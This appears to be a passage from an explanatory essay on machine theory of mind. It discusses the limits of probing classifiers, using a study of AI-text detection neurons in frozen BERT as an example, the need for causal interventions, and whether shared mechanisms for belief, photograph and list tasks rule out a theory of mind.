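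### Readable does not mean used

Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read beliefs from a model's activity instead of looking for selective units. Jamali and colleagues used a probe to tell false-belief stories from true-belief ones. Because a probe combines many units, it can find information that no single unit carries clearly.

But a probe can also read information that the model doesn't use. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), a probe identified text written by GPT-4 with 98.8% accuracy from the activity of BERT, which came out years before GPT-4 and so can't have learned to detect its writing. The probe worked because GPT-4's text differs from human text in ways that BERT's neurons happen to respond to. Belief stories and photograph stories also differ in many such ways.

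The study also set the 53 to 92 neurons most useful for detection to their average values. Accuracy on GPT-4's text fell by only 0.03 percentage points, because thousands of other neurons carried much the same information. So the units a probe relies on may not be the only ones that carry a belief, and the model itself may not rely on them. To show that a model uses what a probe can read, researchers have to change that part of the model's activity and check whether its answer changes to match. Prakash and colleagues did this when they copied a vector from one story to another and the model answered "beer".

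### Could a general mechanism count as theory of mind?

If further experiments confirm that models use largely the same parts to handle Alice's outdated belief, an outdated photograph and a copied list, this would show that the models have no theory of mind only if the term means a dedicated mechanism, as in Leslie's account. Theory of mind is usually defined as an ability, and an ability can depend on parts that also do other things. People need working memory and self-control to pass the Sally story, for example, and they are still considered to have a theory of mind. Stone and Gerrans would explain even human success without any mechanism specific to minds.

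If theory of mind is an ability, a model has to do more with a belief than retrieve an old fact. Beliefs come from what people see and hear, and they lead to different actions depending on what people want. Suppose Alice thinks Bob's food truck is on Elm Avenue, but it has moved to Juniper Lane. If she wants lunch, she will drive to Elm Avenue. If she wants to avoid Bob because she owes him money, she will stay away from Elm Avenue and may run into him on Juniper Lane. A model that sends her to Elm Avenue in both cases has only remembered where the truck used to be. If it predicts both actions correctly, it has used her belief much as a person would, even if the same attention heads also track copied lists.

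Someone who favours a dedicated mechanism could answer that reasoning about Alice requires connecting what she saw, what she wants and what she will do, while photographs and lists don't require this. The experiments on shared mechanisms mostly tested how models retrieve a belief, so models could still have specialised parts for making these connections.

Keller and Eisenmann cite a more permissive view, that we should expect a language model's theory of mind to differ from a person's because the model perceives and processes the world differently. That is a good reason not to insist on human-like units, but it doesn't excuse wrong predictions about Alice, since predicting what people will do is part of what "theory of mind" means.
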